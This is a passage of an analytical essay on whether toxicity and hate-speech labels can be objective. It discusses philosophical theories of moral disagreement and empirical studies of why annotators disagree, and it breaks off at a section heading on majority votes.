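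Cercas Curry and colleagues expect annotators to miss benevolent stereotypes like this one. People do not want to call a statement sexist if they agree with it, because others might then call them sexists. Yet flattering stereotypes can do harm. The authors note, for example, that the Western stereotype of Asians as high achievers leads people to vilify them for achieving too much and to assume they lack social skills. Other stereotypes, such as the claim that women are naturally more nurturing than men, gain acceptance because people present them as biology. The authors suggest asking annotators whether a comment refers to stereotypes about a particular group. A man who thinks women need protecting could answer "yes" without accusing himself of sexism.

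As worded, that question would flag comments that refer to a stereotype in order to criticise it, such as "Some men still think that women need to be protected." It should ask whether the comment endorses or relies on a stereotype. The first premise is also very broad. The authors' examples include the claim that women's bodies are more aesthetically pleasing, which a person could make without hatred. The authors accept this breadth because a label restricted to claims of inferiority would miss much stereotyping. But a "hate speech" label that covers such claims gives little indication of how bad a comment is.

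The argument also does not make toxicity independent of readers, because whether the remark would drive people out of a discussion still depends on how they react to it. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling offence and stereotyping separately, so that a dataset could record both that three of ten annotators found the remark offensive and that it contains a stereotype. They also keep both labels separate from the decision whether a particular forum should allow the remark.

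### Can a culture settle what is sexist?

Most cultures contain rival norms. In a single town, a church may teach that men have a duty to protect women while students at the local college consider that teaching sexist. If the culture's norms determine what is sexist, somebody has to decide whose norms count. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that norms are "inherently fuzzy at the border" and think drawing the border requires continuing negotiation with the communities concerned. A better reply is that the churchgoers and the students both know their culture has long stereotyped women as needing protection. They disagree about whether the stereotype is accurate and whether it demeans women.

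This reply saves the second premise but weakens the conclusion. If "sexist" means only that a statement repeats a stereotype about one sex, the churchgoers can admit that the remark is sexist and see nothing wrong with it. If "sexist" also means that the statement is unjust to women, then, as with slurs, facts about the culture are not enough without a moral premise, because the belief that women are inferior would not become just if everyone in the culture held it.

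Cercas Curry and colleagues do not fully resolve this question. They say researchers can observe a culture's stereotypes, which would let an annotator call a remark sexist even if the whole community approved of it. But they also say a community decides for itself what is acceptable, and if that determines what is sexist, a community that approves of the remark cannot be wrong about it. They need to rely on observable stereotypes to say that all ten annotators could be mistaken.

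People can also agree about which stereotypes exist but disagree about whether a comment contains one. Annotators who know that "women need to be protected" comes from a discussion of shelters for abused wives may still disagree about whether it describes those women or women in general. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that individual annotators differ because sexism offends them to different degrees. That cannot be the whole explanation, since two annotators who are equally unbothered may read the comment differently. The researchers also suggest that annotators without the relevant experience may fail to recognise a stereotype, though they add that belonging to the targeted group is not necessarily enough.

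The authors also concede that it is probably impossible to recruit annotators who would recognise every instance, and that people generally classify things by comparing them with typical examples, not by applying strict definitions. Neither concession shows that there is nothing to recognise. "Women are too emotional to vote" is a typical example of sexism, and an annotator who sees no stereotype in it has made a mistake. A comment that only partly resembles the typical examples may have no correct classification, in which case disagreement among careful annotators would not be a sign of error.

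Even a clear verdict would hold only relative to a culture, as Cercas Curry and colleagues accept. They distinguish subjectivity, which concerns individual perspectives, from relativism, on which the criteria of judgement depend on a culture or society, and they describe racism and sexism as culturally relative. People can still be wrong about facts that vary from place to place. Driving on the left is legal in London but illegal in Paris, and a driver in Paris who believes otherwise is mistaken, however sincere she is. An annotator can likewise be mistaken about a culture's stereotypes, so a dataset maker can call some labels wrong, even though a critic could object that relativism only replaces disagreement between annotators with disagreement between cultures. The dataset maker must still say which culture and period the labels are meant for. That is difficult when a comment's author,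 its target and its annotator live in three different countries, and Cercas Curry and colleagues give no rule for choosing which country's culture to use.

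## Can "this is toxic" be true for everyone?

Facts about a culture or a word's history can show that a remark repeats a stereotype, but calling the remark unjust is a moral judgement. Many people would say that moral judgements are subjective and that toxicity labels must therefore be too. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "subjective", because its opposite, "objective", has at least three meanings.

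### Three meanings of "objective"

A fact can be objective in the sense that it does not depend on anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares two facts about a diamond. The diamond would still be carbon if everyone came to believe it wasn't, but it would be worth more than $1,000 if everyone came to believe it was.

Most moral facts depend on minds in some way, since hurting people is wrong partly because of how it feels to them. So the philosopher Elizabeth Tropman proposes, roughly, that a moral fact is objective unless it depends only on what somebody thinks or feels about the thing. If a protective manager keeps a woman off the better-paid night shift, the harm to her is objective in this sense because it depends on her wages and not only on how anybody feels about his decision.

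A judgement can also be objective in the sense that it holds for everyone, so if competent judges give opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong. The encyclopedia calls this absolutism and distinguishes it from independence of attitudes. For example, if the universe assigned different duties to different castes, those duties would not depend on anyone's attitudes, but the same act could be wrong for one caste and right for another.

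Finally, people call a result objective when a public procedure decides it, as counting ballots decides an election. Anyone who recounts the ballots should get the same result, even if the voters chose on a whim.

A label can be objective in one of these ways without the others. If seven of ten annotators vote that "women need to be protected" is not toxic, anyone can check the count, but the result depends on the annotators' attitudes, and another ten might vote differently. Whether the remark has ever caused a woman to lose a night shift does not depend on what annotators think, but there may be no procedure for finding out. The claim that most women in Leeds would resent the remark is about attitudes, but it is true or false for everyone.

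### An argument that somebody must be mistaken

Suppose that Ana labels "women need to be protected" toxic and Ben labels it not toxic. Both have read the whole conversation, know the stereotype and are paying attention. It is tempting to say that neither of them is wrong. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Kölbel then sets out a short argument that this is impossible. Applied to Ana and Ben, it runs:

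1. If the remark is toxic, Ben believes something untrue.
2. If the remark is not toxic, Ana believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. Either way, therefore, one of them has made a mistake.

The argument does not rely on anything special about toxicity, so it would also prove that somebody is mistaken when two people disagree about whether sardines are tasty. Kölbel finds this hard to accept. If two people disagree about how many others are in the room, they assume that one of them has miscounted, but they don't assume that either is mistaken when they disagree about sardines. Even so, according to the philosopher Crispin Wright, most theorists now reject the idea of faultless disagreement as incoherent. Different theories of moral truth lead to different answers to the argument.

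### Realism

Moral realists hold that moral judgements can be true and that their truth does not depend on our attitudes. On their view, either Ana or Ben is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. Ordinary language supports this view. People ask whether a comment is toxic, believe that it is, and reason that if it is toxic, the site should hide it. The encyclopedia notes that moral words work in such sentences just as "brown" does, which is what we would expect if they described properties.

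Realists have more trouble explaining how a fact independent of everyone's attitudes could require anybody to do anything, and how people could discover it. If Ana and Ben disagree even though both know the relevant facts and have thought carefully, it is unclear what the mistaken one has missed.

One reply is that a person can believe something false without being at fault. A juror who reasons well from misleading evidence may convict an innocent man. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a view of this kind, on which one party to a disagreement believes something false but both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realists can accept faultless disagreement if they understand it this way. Kölbel objects that a fully informed person with a flawless method should not end up with a false belief, and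 should at least have suspended judgement out of caution.

That is a good objection if Ana and Ben are fully informed, but actual annotators never are. Ben may know that the stereotype exists without knowing how it has harmed the women around him. A realist can always suspect a gap like this, often reasonably, but that means no disagreement between real people could show realism to be false.

### Whose responses count?

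Another option is to treat toxicity as a response-dependent property, one that a comment has because of how certain observers would respond to it:

> x is toxic if and only if observers O, in conditions C, would respond to x with R.

People can still be wrong about such properties. MacFarlane (2014) notes in *Assessment Sensitivity* that many philosophers think being red is a matter of affecting human vision in certain ways. Yet a colour-blind person who calls a green fruit red is mistaken. Similarly, if O is most women who use a forum and R is leaving it, Ben can be wrong about whether a remark is toxic, however sure he feels.

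In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) gives this kind of definition for value. Values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis says we must then settle who "we" are, which conditions are ideal and what attitude valuing is. He calls the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true.

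In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a more demanding standard, the reaction of an observer who knows all the non-moral facts, has no personal interest in the matter and is dispassionate. If every such observer would disapprove of the remark about women, Ana's label would be right for everyone, even if all ten actual annotators sided with Ben. Its correctness would still depend on the attitudes of a hypothetical observer.

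Dataset makers cannot recruit an ideal observer, but they fill in the same three blanks whether or not they mean to:

| Part of the definition | What fills it in | Perspective's choice | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers (O) | Recruitment | Crowd workers who passed a test | Women who use the forum |
| Conditions (C) | Instructions and what annotators see | The comment alone, with eight examples for guidance | The whole conversation |
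| Response (R) | Response scale | A rating from "very toxic" to "not toxic" | Leaving the discussion |

Changing any of these choices could change a comment's label without anyone changing their mind. Perspective's choices also did not match its own definition of toxicity, which mentions leaving a discussion. Its annotators gave a rating, which is at best evidence about who would leave. The test used to qualify annotators is also a problem, because somebody had already decided which of its comments were toxic. If toxicity is just whatever qualified annotators respond to, nobody can choose the annotators by checking that they recognise it.

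The definition also leaves open how many observers must respond. In a varied group, hardly any comment will be toxic if everyone must respond, and almost every comment will be if one person is enough. Narrowing the group avoids this, but then a comment may be toxic for one group and not for another.

A deeper difficulty is explaining why anyone should care about the chosen response. In the encyclopedia's example, someone is thinking of stealing a newspaper. An ideal observer might disapprove, but drunken Vikings would cheer. Calling the ideal observer's disapproval "wrongness" does not explain why it should matter more to the thief than the Vikings' applause. Some philosophers reply that the ideal observer should be a better-informed version of the person deciding. People have reason to care what they would think if they knew more. But a fully informed Ana might still disagree with a fully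 informed Ben, and the remark would then be toxic relative to her but not to him.

Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, suggests a different reply. People may ask what is valuable to go through the thinking and feeling that the question demands, not just to get the answer. An oracle who announced the answer would then be unwelcome, like someone who gives away the ending of a thriller. This is plausible for someone examining her own commitments, but a dataset maker wants the answer and would gladly accept it from an oracle.

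The dataset maker can reply more simply that if a site's operators want women to stay in its discussions, they have a reason to care which comments would make women leave. That reason depends on their aim, so someone with a different aim could choose different observers.

Svavarsdóttir also doubts that Lewis has captured the ordinary concept of value, because someone may care a lot about keeping their surroundings clean and neat, yet doubt that this has great value. She thinks the theory might do better as a proposal to reform the concept. Her objection matters less for toxicity, because dataset makers already define the word for their own purposes.

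Once the dataset makers have specified O, C and R, Ana and Ben can settle part of their dispute with a survey. The answer will be true for everyone, even though it is about attitudes. But a survey cannot show whether the remark *merits* the response, which is the question of warranted offence again.

### True for Ana and false for Ben

Contextualists try to avoid the conflict by reinterpreting what Ana and Ben believe. In a simple version of this view, "toxic" means "toxic by my standards", much as "local" means local to a particular place. Ana's label is true if the remark violates her standards, and Ben's is true if it doesn't violate his. This explains why each can be confident without claiming better judgement than the other.

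If "toxic" means "violates my standards", however, Ana and Ben do not disagree when she calls a remark toxic and he denies it. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, compares such cases to one person saying "My name is John" and another replying "My name is not John". If Ana had said "This violates my standards", Ben could not sensibly have answered "No, it doesn't" on the ground that it does not violate his. But when she calls the remark toxic, he can sensibly answer "No, it isn't" on that ground.

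A contextualist can reply that people in a conversation share a standard, or at least are trying to establish one, and that they disagree about whether the remark meets it. MacFarlane grants that this explains disputes within a conversation, but he thinks people can also disagree without conversing. As a child he called fish sticks delicious. He now denies that they are, and he seems to disagree with his earlier self even though the two cannot have a conversation.

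Annotators who work alone are not having a conversation either, but a dataset's instructions could give them a shared standard. Contextualism is quite plausible for labels from two datasets with different definitions. If the remark is toxic under one definition because women would leave, and non-toxic under the other because it is polite, the two labels may not conflict. Contextualism is less plausible for Ana and Ben, who have the same instructions.

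Relativists preserve the disagreement by saying that Ana affirms and Ben denies the same claim, but that its truth varies with the assessor's perspective. We already accept that a claim's truth can vary with time, since the claim that Joe is sitting can be true at two o'clock and false at three. Kölbel would therefore weaken the third step of the argument to say that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true *in one's own perspective*, so neither Ana nor Ben need be mistaken.

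A relativist can answer that Ana and Ben are disagreeing rather than talking past each other, because there is no perspective from which both labels are right. From each one's perspective, the other's label is wrong. By contrast, if one person says at two o'clock that Joe is sitting and another denies it at three, they are not disagreeing, because both statements could be accurate.

Relativism also differs from contextualism over what people should do when their standards change. Suppose Ana called the remark harmless last year, when her standards were different. According to MacFarlane's *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity*, the practical difference is that relativists expect a speaker to retract such a claim if it is false by her present standards. A contextualist would expect her to say it was true by her standards at the time. Relativism seems to fit better here, because people who come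 to see a remark as sexist usually think they were wrong before.

Wright (2016) explains in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge* that MacFarlane's relativism about truth can apply to some subjects and not others. It therefore need not apply to itself, so it can avoid the objection that relativism refutes itself by being only relatively true.

Explaining why the disagreement should matter is harder. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that the faultless disagreements relativists describe never rationally require either side to change its mind. If Ana learns that Ben disagrees with her about how many people are in a room, she has a reason to count again. But if relativism about toxicity is true and both have applied their own standards correctly, she has no such reason to reconsider her label. A relativist might reply that Ana and Ben still have to agree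 on what the site should do, but that gives them a reason to negotiate, not to doubt their labels.

Toxicity also differs from taste, where relativism is most attractive. MacFarlane points out that it would be bizarre to say "I'm not sure whether espresso is tasty, but I hate how it tastes." But it isn't odd to say "I don't mind this remark, but I'm not sure whether it's toxic." People call food tasty when they like it, and they don't use "toxic" in the same way. A relativist could reply that toxicity depends on Ana's standards for how people should treat one another, not on her immediate feelings. That view is possible, but the comparison with food gives it little support.

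### No claim, or no true claim

Expressivists doubt that Ana and Ben are stating facts. A. J. Ayer thought that somebody who says "Stealing money is wrong" is expressing disapproval of stealing, not describing it, as if saying "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of voice. Allan Gibbard argued more subtly in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that people who call a feeling warranted are expressing their acceptance of norms that permit it. On this account, if Ana says offence at the remark is warranted, she is endorsing norms that Ben rejects.

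Expressivism explains why moral disputes are so heated and why settling the facts often fails to end them. It also explains how Ana and Ben can disagree even if neither has a false belief. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson, whom MacFarlane quotes, said that people disagree in attitude when they have opposed attitudes that cannot both be satisfied. If Ana wants the site to hide the remark and Ben wants it to stay visible, they disagree in this way.

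The best-known objection to expressivism is the Frege–Geach problem. Someone can say "If this remark is toxic, then so is the reply" without disapproving of either. If "toxic" only expresses disapproval, it is unclear what the word means in that sentence, or how the sentence could be part of a valid argument. Simon Blackburn has tried to show that expressivists can justify using moral words in such sentences and even calling moral judgements true.

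Kölbel argues that if this succeeds, the argument about Ana and Ben returns, because it can be made without the word "true". An expressivist who accepts ordinary logic will presumably also accept that it is a mistake to judge a remark toxic if it is not, and that is enough to show that either Ana or Ben is mistaken. The expressivist can add that saying which of them is mistaken means taking a side, not reporting a fact from a neutral position, but this still gives up the simple idea that nobody is wrong.

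Error theorists think that Ana and Ben are both trying to state facts, but that no such facts exist. J. L. Mackie, who coined the term in 1977, argued that moral judgements assume there are objective demands, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. He thought such demands would be unlike anything else we know of in the natural world and concluded that they do not exist. If calling the remark toxic implies such a demand, Ana's label is untrue. Ben's label is true if it means only that the remark is not toxic, but untrue if it means that the remark is morally acceptable, because that is a moral judgement too.

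One can reply that moral words do not commit us to anything as strange as objective demands. The encyclopedia quotes Lewis as conceding that, strictly speaking, genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition, but that, loosely speaking, the name "value" may go to something that deserves it imperfectly, such as what we would be disposed to value. This reply works especially well for the part of the definition of toxicity about making someone leave a discussion, because a comment can be likely to do that even if there are no objective demands. It works less well for "disrespectful" and "unreasonable," since using them seems to imply a claim about how people ought to behave.

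### Does disagreement show that there is no truth?

Disagreement among careful annotators is not enough to show that there is no truth about toxicity, though people sometimes argue that it is. In *Disagreements*, Cohnitz and Marques describe a more careful argument from philosophers, that there are no objective truths about a subject if disagreements about it are *faultless*. Ana and Ben's disagreement does not establish that neither is at fault.

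The argument also depends on what "faultless" means. If it means that neither Ana nor Ben was careless or irrational, their disagreement could well be faultless, but a realist can accept that and still say that one of them believes something false. Even in aesthetics, Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, the kind of faultless disagreement we find is compatible with realism. If "faultless" instead means that neither of them believes anything untrue, it follows that no single truth holds for both, but only because the premise already assumes it. Even that conclusion would not mean that there is no truth at all, since contextualists and relativists can call both labels true.

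Persistent disagreement may still be evidence that there is no single right answer. If Ana and Ben have shared everything they know and checked their reasoning, a clash of attitudes may best explain why they still disagree. But we first have to rule out other explanations. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes comments that are ambiguous from comments that are clear but open to several valid perspectives. "I will take this bitch out" may be about a dog or a woman, and more context could settle which. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people can dispute whether boomers are a target of hate speech. Only the second kind of dispute suggests that there may be no single right answer, and it does not prove this.

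Confidence is also an unreliable guide. MacFarlane cites a study in which students took an English grammar test. Those who scored in the bottom quarter on average placed themselves at about the sixtieth percentile, and they did not lower their estimates after seeing how their answers differed from other students'. Their persistence was no reason to doubt that the test had right answers.

### Would every label be equally good?

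If there is no truth about whether the remark is toxic, it may seem that one label is as good as another. Cercas Curry and colleagues object to treating hate speech as subjective partly because they think this gives equal validity to every position on sexism or racism.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because one label can be better than another for reasons other than truth. An annotator who labels comments without reading them does worse work than Ana or Ben, whatever we conclude about moral truth. A label can also be better because it predicts who will leave a discussion, applies the dataset's definition consistently, or helps a site treat its users fairly. Khurana and colleagues call a task subjective when it has multiple *plausible* labels, so even a subjective task can have implausible ones.

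None of the theories above implies that all labels are equally good. If toxicity is response-dependent, some labels will misreport the response, just as a $5 price tag would be wrong for the $1,000 diamond. A relativist thinks that some labels are true and others false from any perspective. People can be mistaken even from their own perspective. Kölbel gives the example of a man who misjudges which of two film stars is prettier because he has forgotten what one of them looked like. For an expressivist, saying that all labels are equally good would express indifference between them, and expressivism doesn't require anyone to be indifferent.

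Even an error theorist can prefer one label to another. An error theorist who denies that torture is wrong is not saying that it is permissible, since that would be another moral claim. Likewise, if "equally good" means that all labels deserve equal respect, an error theorist has no more reason to accept that all labels are equally good than to accept that Ana's label deserves more respect. A site's owner who accepts error theory can still want women to stay in its discussions, and labels that identify the comments driving them away would serve that purpose better than random labels.

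## Why do annotators disagree about toxicity?

Unlike Ana and Ben, real annotators are sometimes careless or lack context. If three of ten annotators label "women need to be protected" toxic, one may have clicked the wrong button, another may think the instructions cover polite sexism, and the third may remember a manager who kept her off the night shift. Only the third label clearly reflects a different perspective, but all three look the same in the dataset.

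### Sorting the disagreements

One way to separate these causes is to go back to the comments, as Schouten and colleagues did with 47 from ToxiREX. The annotators had answered eight questions about each comment's toxic implication, such as whom it targeted. The researchers sorted the disagreements into five kinds. Many comments involved several kinds, so the table counts each comment under its most serious one:

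| Kind | Meaning | Example | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Somebody made a slip | An annotator chooses an answer by mistake | 6% |
| Orthogonal | The answers differ, but all are correct | A comment says police behaved badly, or behaved badly compared with protesters | 32% |
| Subjective | The readings differ, but each side accepts the other as legitimate | A comment attacks the Republican Party, or only its far-right Trump supporters | 36% |
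| Disjunct | None of the other explanations fits | A comment about jailing two rival groups together wishes them harm, or accuses them of bad behaviour | 21% |
| Conditional | The disagreement only follows from an earlier one | Annotators who disagree about whether there is a comparison also disagree about who is in it | Not counted |

The annotators gave identical answers to all eight questions for the remaining 4%. On any single question, at most 9% of comments had disjunct disagreement and no other kind.

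So for about two in five comments, the disagreement disappeared once the annotators corrected their slips and accepted each other's equally good answers. Most of the "subjective" cases were differences in interpretation, which can arise between people with the same values. The researchers chose comments whose toxicity the annotators already agreed on, so the proportions might be quite different for disputes over whether a comment is toxic at all.

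Vague instructions are another source of disagreement. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues first asked people what they look for when deciding whether a post is toxic. About 60% mentioned insults and a third mentioned attacks on people's identity, but only 19% mentioned profanity and about 10% off-topic or unconstructive posts. Two people could therefore disagree about a friendly message full of swear words just because they understand "toxic" differently. Even when all five raters in the main survey called a comment toxic, they chose identical categories for it, such as "insult" or "threat", only 0.4% of the time.

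Annotators' labels may also depend on what they think the labels are for. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than that it had the features the code prohibited. An annotator who expects a website to delete whatever she labels toxic might be similarly reluctant to use the label. Annotators also judge posts differently when they know the author's probable race or dialect.

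Finally, people disagree with their own earlier labels. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence and later labelled the same material again. Krippendorff's alpha between a person's first and second labels averaged only 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different people. Experts were more consistent, at 0.51. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since people learn with practice, and toxicity labels may be more stable than these. But if toxicity labels are no more stable, much of the disagreement between Ana and Ben could also arise if Ana labelled the same comments again a month later.

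*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking whether each annotator gives the same item the same label twice. Even if annotators differ from one another, as people do about their favourite ice cream, we expect each of them to be consistent. Professional experience does not remove disagreement. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite a kappa of only 0.46 between two expert moderators.

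### Beliefs about race and speech

To find out how much people's beliefs affect their judgments of toxicity, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and were neither vulgar nor anti-Black. The last five, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swear words but no slurs. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs.

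The table shows how people's beliefs correlate with their average ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and −1 would mean that one falls perfectly as the other rises. A dash means that there was no significant correlation.

| | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | Dialect posts, rated as racist | Swearing, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
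| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | – | – |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

People's racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist they found the anti-Black posts (the squared correlation, 0.57² ≈ 0.33), but less than 1% of the variation for the dialect posts.

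The strong result is not very surprising. The questionnaire on racist beliefs measured, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with a post are unlikely to call it racist. But the disagreement still clearly comes from people's views rather than from carelessness.

The participants' own race mattered much less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5). The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found those posts, or in how offensive they found the dialect posts.

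In a second study, designed to be more like ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The associations for anti-Black posts were in the same direction as in the first study, and conservatives rated dialect posts as more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated better with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than of those who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

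### Identity and experience

The main survey by Kumar and colleagues was much larger. Each of 17,280 Americans rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, without seeing the conversations they came from. Each of the 107,620 comments had five ratings, and the researchers deliberately included many they expected to be contentious. Raters disagreed at least slightly about 85% of the comments.

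With other traits held constant, the odds that an LGBTQ+ participant would call a random comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, but 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others targeted. Religion had the largest effect. People who considered it very important had 1.84 times the odds of people who considered it unimportant. Participants answered the questions about their experiences after rating the comments, so the task may have influenced what they remembered or reported.

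Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did liberals and conservatives. Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators were less likely to object to anti-Black posts and more likely to object to swearing. These differences can cancel out in a mixture of comments, so the two political results may not conflict.

The same may be true of gender. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) reanalysed four datasets, including those of Kumar and Sap, and looked for comments whose ratings clustered around two answers. Gender and race consistently helped to explain these splits. They also used simulated ratings to show that if men object to one comment and women to another, pooling the two comments hides the difference between the sexes.

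### From groups to individuals

We may still learn little about any one annotator from a difference between groups. Suppose that 30 of 100 annotators who are not LGBTQ+ call a comment toxic. Their odds of doing so are 30/70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.64 gives odds of 0.70 for LGBTQ+ annotators, so about 41 of 100 would call it toxic.

Despite this substantial difference, the best guess for any annotator's label would be "not toxic" in both groups. That guess would be right for 70 people in one group and 59 in the other, and knowing an annotator's group would not improve it. Group membership would change the best guess only for comments that most of one group called toxic and most of the other did not. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is known as the ecological fallacy.

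Kumar and colleagues found signs of this when they tried to personalise Perspective. They looked for the score above which a filter should hide comments, and judged it by the comments participants had said they did not want to see. The filter was right 37% of the time with the best single threshold for everyone. Separate thresholds for demographic groups changed accuracy by between −2.7% and +20.6%, and grouping by age helped most. A separate threshold for each person raised average accuracy to 68%.

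The gain from personalisation is probably exaggerated. The researchers describe no test on fresh ratings, so they apparently fitted each person's threshold to the same 20 comments they used to evaluate it. They also chose thresholds using a measure that doesn't count comments correctly left alone, which helps explain why the shared filter did worse than a coin toss. Still, people in the same demographic group clearly wanted different filters.

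Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, ran a stricter test on 5,002 of Kumar's annotators. They trained a model to predict each person's labels, then added a component shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they assigned people to groups at random. The real groups predicted labels no better than the random ones. For women's labels, the model scored 62.25 out of 100 with real gender groups, 62.41 with random groups and 62.23 with no groups. But the model had already learned from each person's other labels, so demographics might still help predict the labels of someone new.

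In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3, to predict individual annotators' ratings. They gave it either the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an ID number that linked each annotator's ratings. The five datasets covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 2,614 annotators in total.

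When the model had seen other ratings by the same annotator, demographics improved its predictions somewhat, but the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made little difference. When the annotator was new, demographics hardly helped.

The researchers then found that the apparent benefit of demographics for familiar annotators came mostly from people with a unique combination of traits. The offensiveness dataset, for example, had only one Asian man aged 30 to 34 with a college degree. His profile identified him, so the model could learn his rating habits without learning anything about Asian men in general. For common profiles, demographics brought no consistent improvement.

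Demographics could still matter despite this result. The model was fairly small, all the annotators were American, and for the test on new annotators, the model was trained on offensiveness ratings from only 183 people. The researchers expect group differences to be strongest when texts are about the annotators' own groups, but most of these texts were not. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that ratings differed between members of targeted groups and outsiders, although outsiders gave lower ratings for some groups and higher ratings for others.

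*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with different methods. It reanalysed four datasets, including Kumar's, correcting for how strict each annotator was and how bad each comment was. Without this correction, 20 ratings by one strict woman can look like 20 separate pieces of evidence that women are strict. After it, demographic traits rarely mattered on their own. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) likewise found no significant effect of gender on sexism labels after allowing for differences between tweets and between annotators.

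Ratings often depended on the combination of annotator and comment. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and in another dataset women tended to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution.

In Kumar's data, the traits that consistently mattered on their own were whether the annotator was happy to see the comment and whether they thought a site should remove it. Both are nearly judgments of toxicity themselves. If LGBTQ+ annotators find more comments toxic, they will probably want more of them removed, so their identity will explain little in an analysis that already includes their views on removal. Maurer and colleagues therefore do not refute the original finding about LGBTQ+ participants.

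### How much of the disagreement is perspective?

None of these studies gives a single figure for the share of disagreement that comes from perspective. Perspective matters a great deal when a comment touches on a belief that annotators disagree about, as the ratings of anti-Black posts show. The beliefs that Sap and colleagues measured explain much less about the ratings of dialect and swearing.

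The success of the ID numbers shows that annotators have stable habits, but these need not reflect a perspective, meaning a set of values or experiences. An annotator who always avoids the ends of a rating scale is easy to predict, and so is one who always misunderstands the instructions in the same way.

Some disagreement also can't be traced to differences between groups. For some comments in the Kumar and Sap datasets, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that ratings were split within every possible group of at least three raters. They suspect that the relevant group was missing from the five or six people who rated each comment. That is possible, but with so few ratings, one or two mistakes could have the same effect.

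Associations can also depend on which individuals take part. When Maurer and colleagues split one dataset's annotators into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the associations appeared in both. A dataset maker who recruits a few women therefore cannot assume that they will label comments as other women would.

### Does the cause of a label show whether it is right?

Fleisig and colleagues separate two meanings of "bias", a word we may use to dismiss a judgement when we learn that it came from someone's upbringing or politics. An annotator is statistically biased if her labels are far from the average, and socially biased if she is prejudiced. She can be statistically biased without being prejudiced, for example if she differs from the average because she knows more about the targeted community. In that case, the majority may be the prejudiced ones.

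A judgement that comes from an annotator's experience can still be correct. The woman who lost the better-paid shift may call "women need to be protected" toxic because of what happened to her. Her experience may have taught her how people use that idea to exclude women, but it may also lead her to see sexism in a remark about shelters for abused wives. How much weight her label deserves depends on whether her experience makes her better at telling sexist remarks from ones that aren't.

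We have reason to distrust a label if whatever caused it would have produced the same label whatever the comment said. For example, if an annotator dislikes African American English so much that they label every post written in it offensive, their labels give us no evidence about whether any particular post is offensive, though they may still be right about a post that contains a real insult.

Statistics about groups cannot show which annotators are right. Kumar and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ participants may notice toxicity that others miss, and that people who have often seen abuse may have become desensitised to it. Both suggestions are plausible, but each group's odds of calling a comment toxic would be the same if the first group were too sensitive and the second had a better sense of proportion. Very religious participants had even higher odds than LGBTQ+ participants, and few people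 would conclude from this alone that they are the best judges of toxicity. To find out who is right about a comment, we have to examine the comment and the reasons people give for their labels.

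## What does a consensus label measure?

Nobody can examine the reasons behind every label in a dataset of two million comments, so dataset makers usually take a vote, and they have good reasons to. If one of ten annotators clicks the wrong button, the other nine outvote her. Each annotator's opinion counts equally, so the dataset maker doesn't have to work out who has better judgement, which is hard to establish. Anyone with the same instructions and the same crowdsourcing platform can repeat the procedure cheaply. A vote also gives a single answer to a moderator who must either hide the comment "women need to be protected" or leave it up.

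### The arithmetic of a majority

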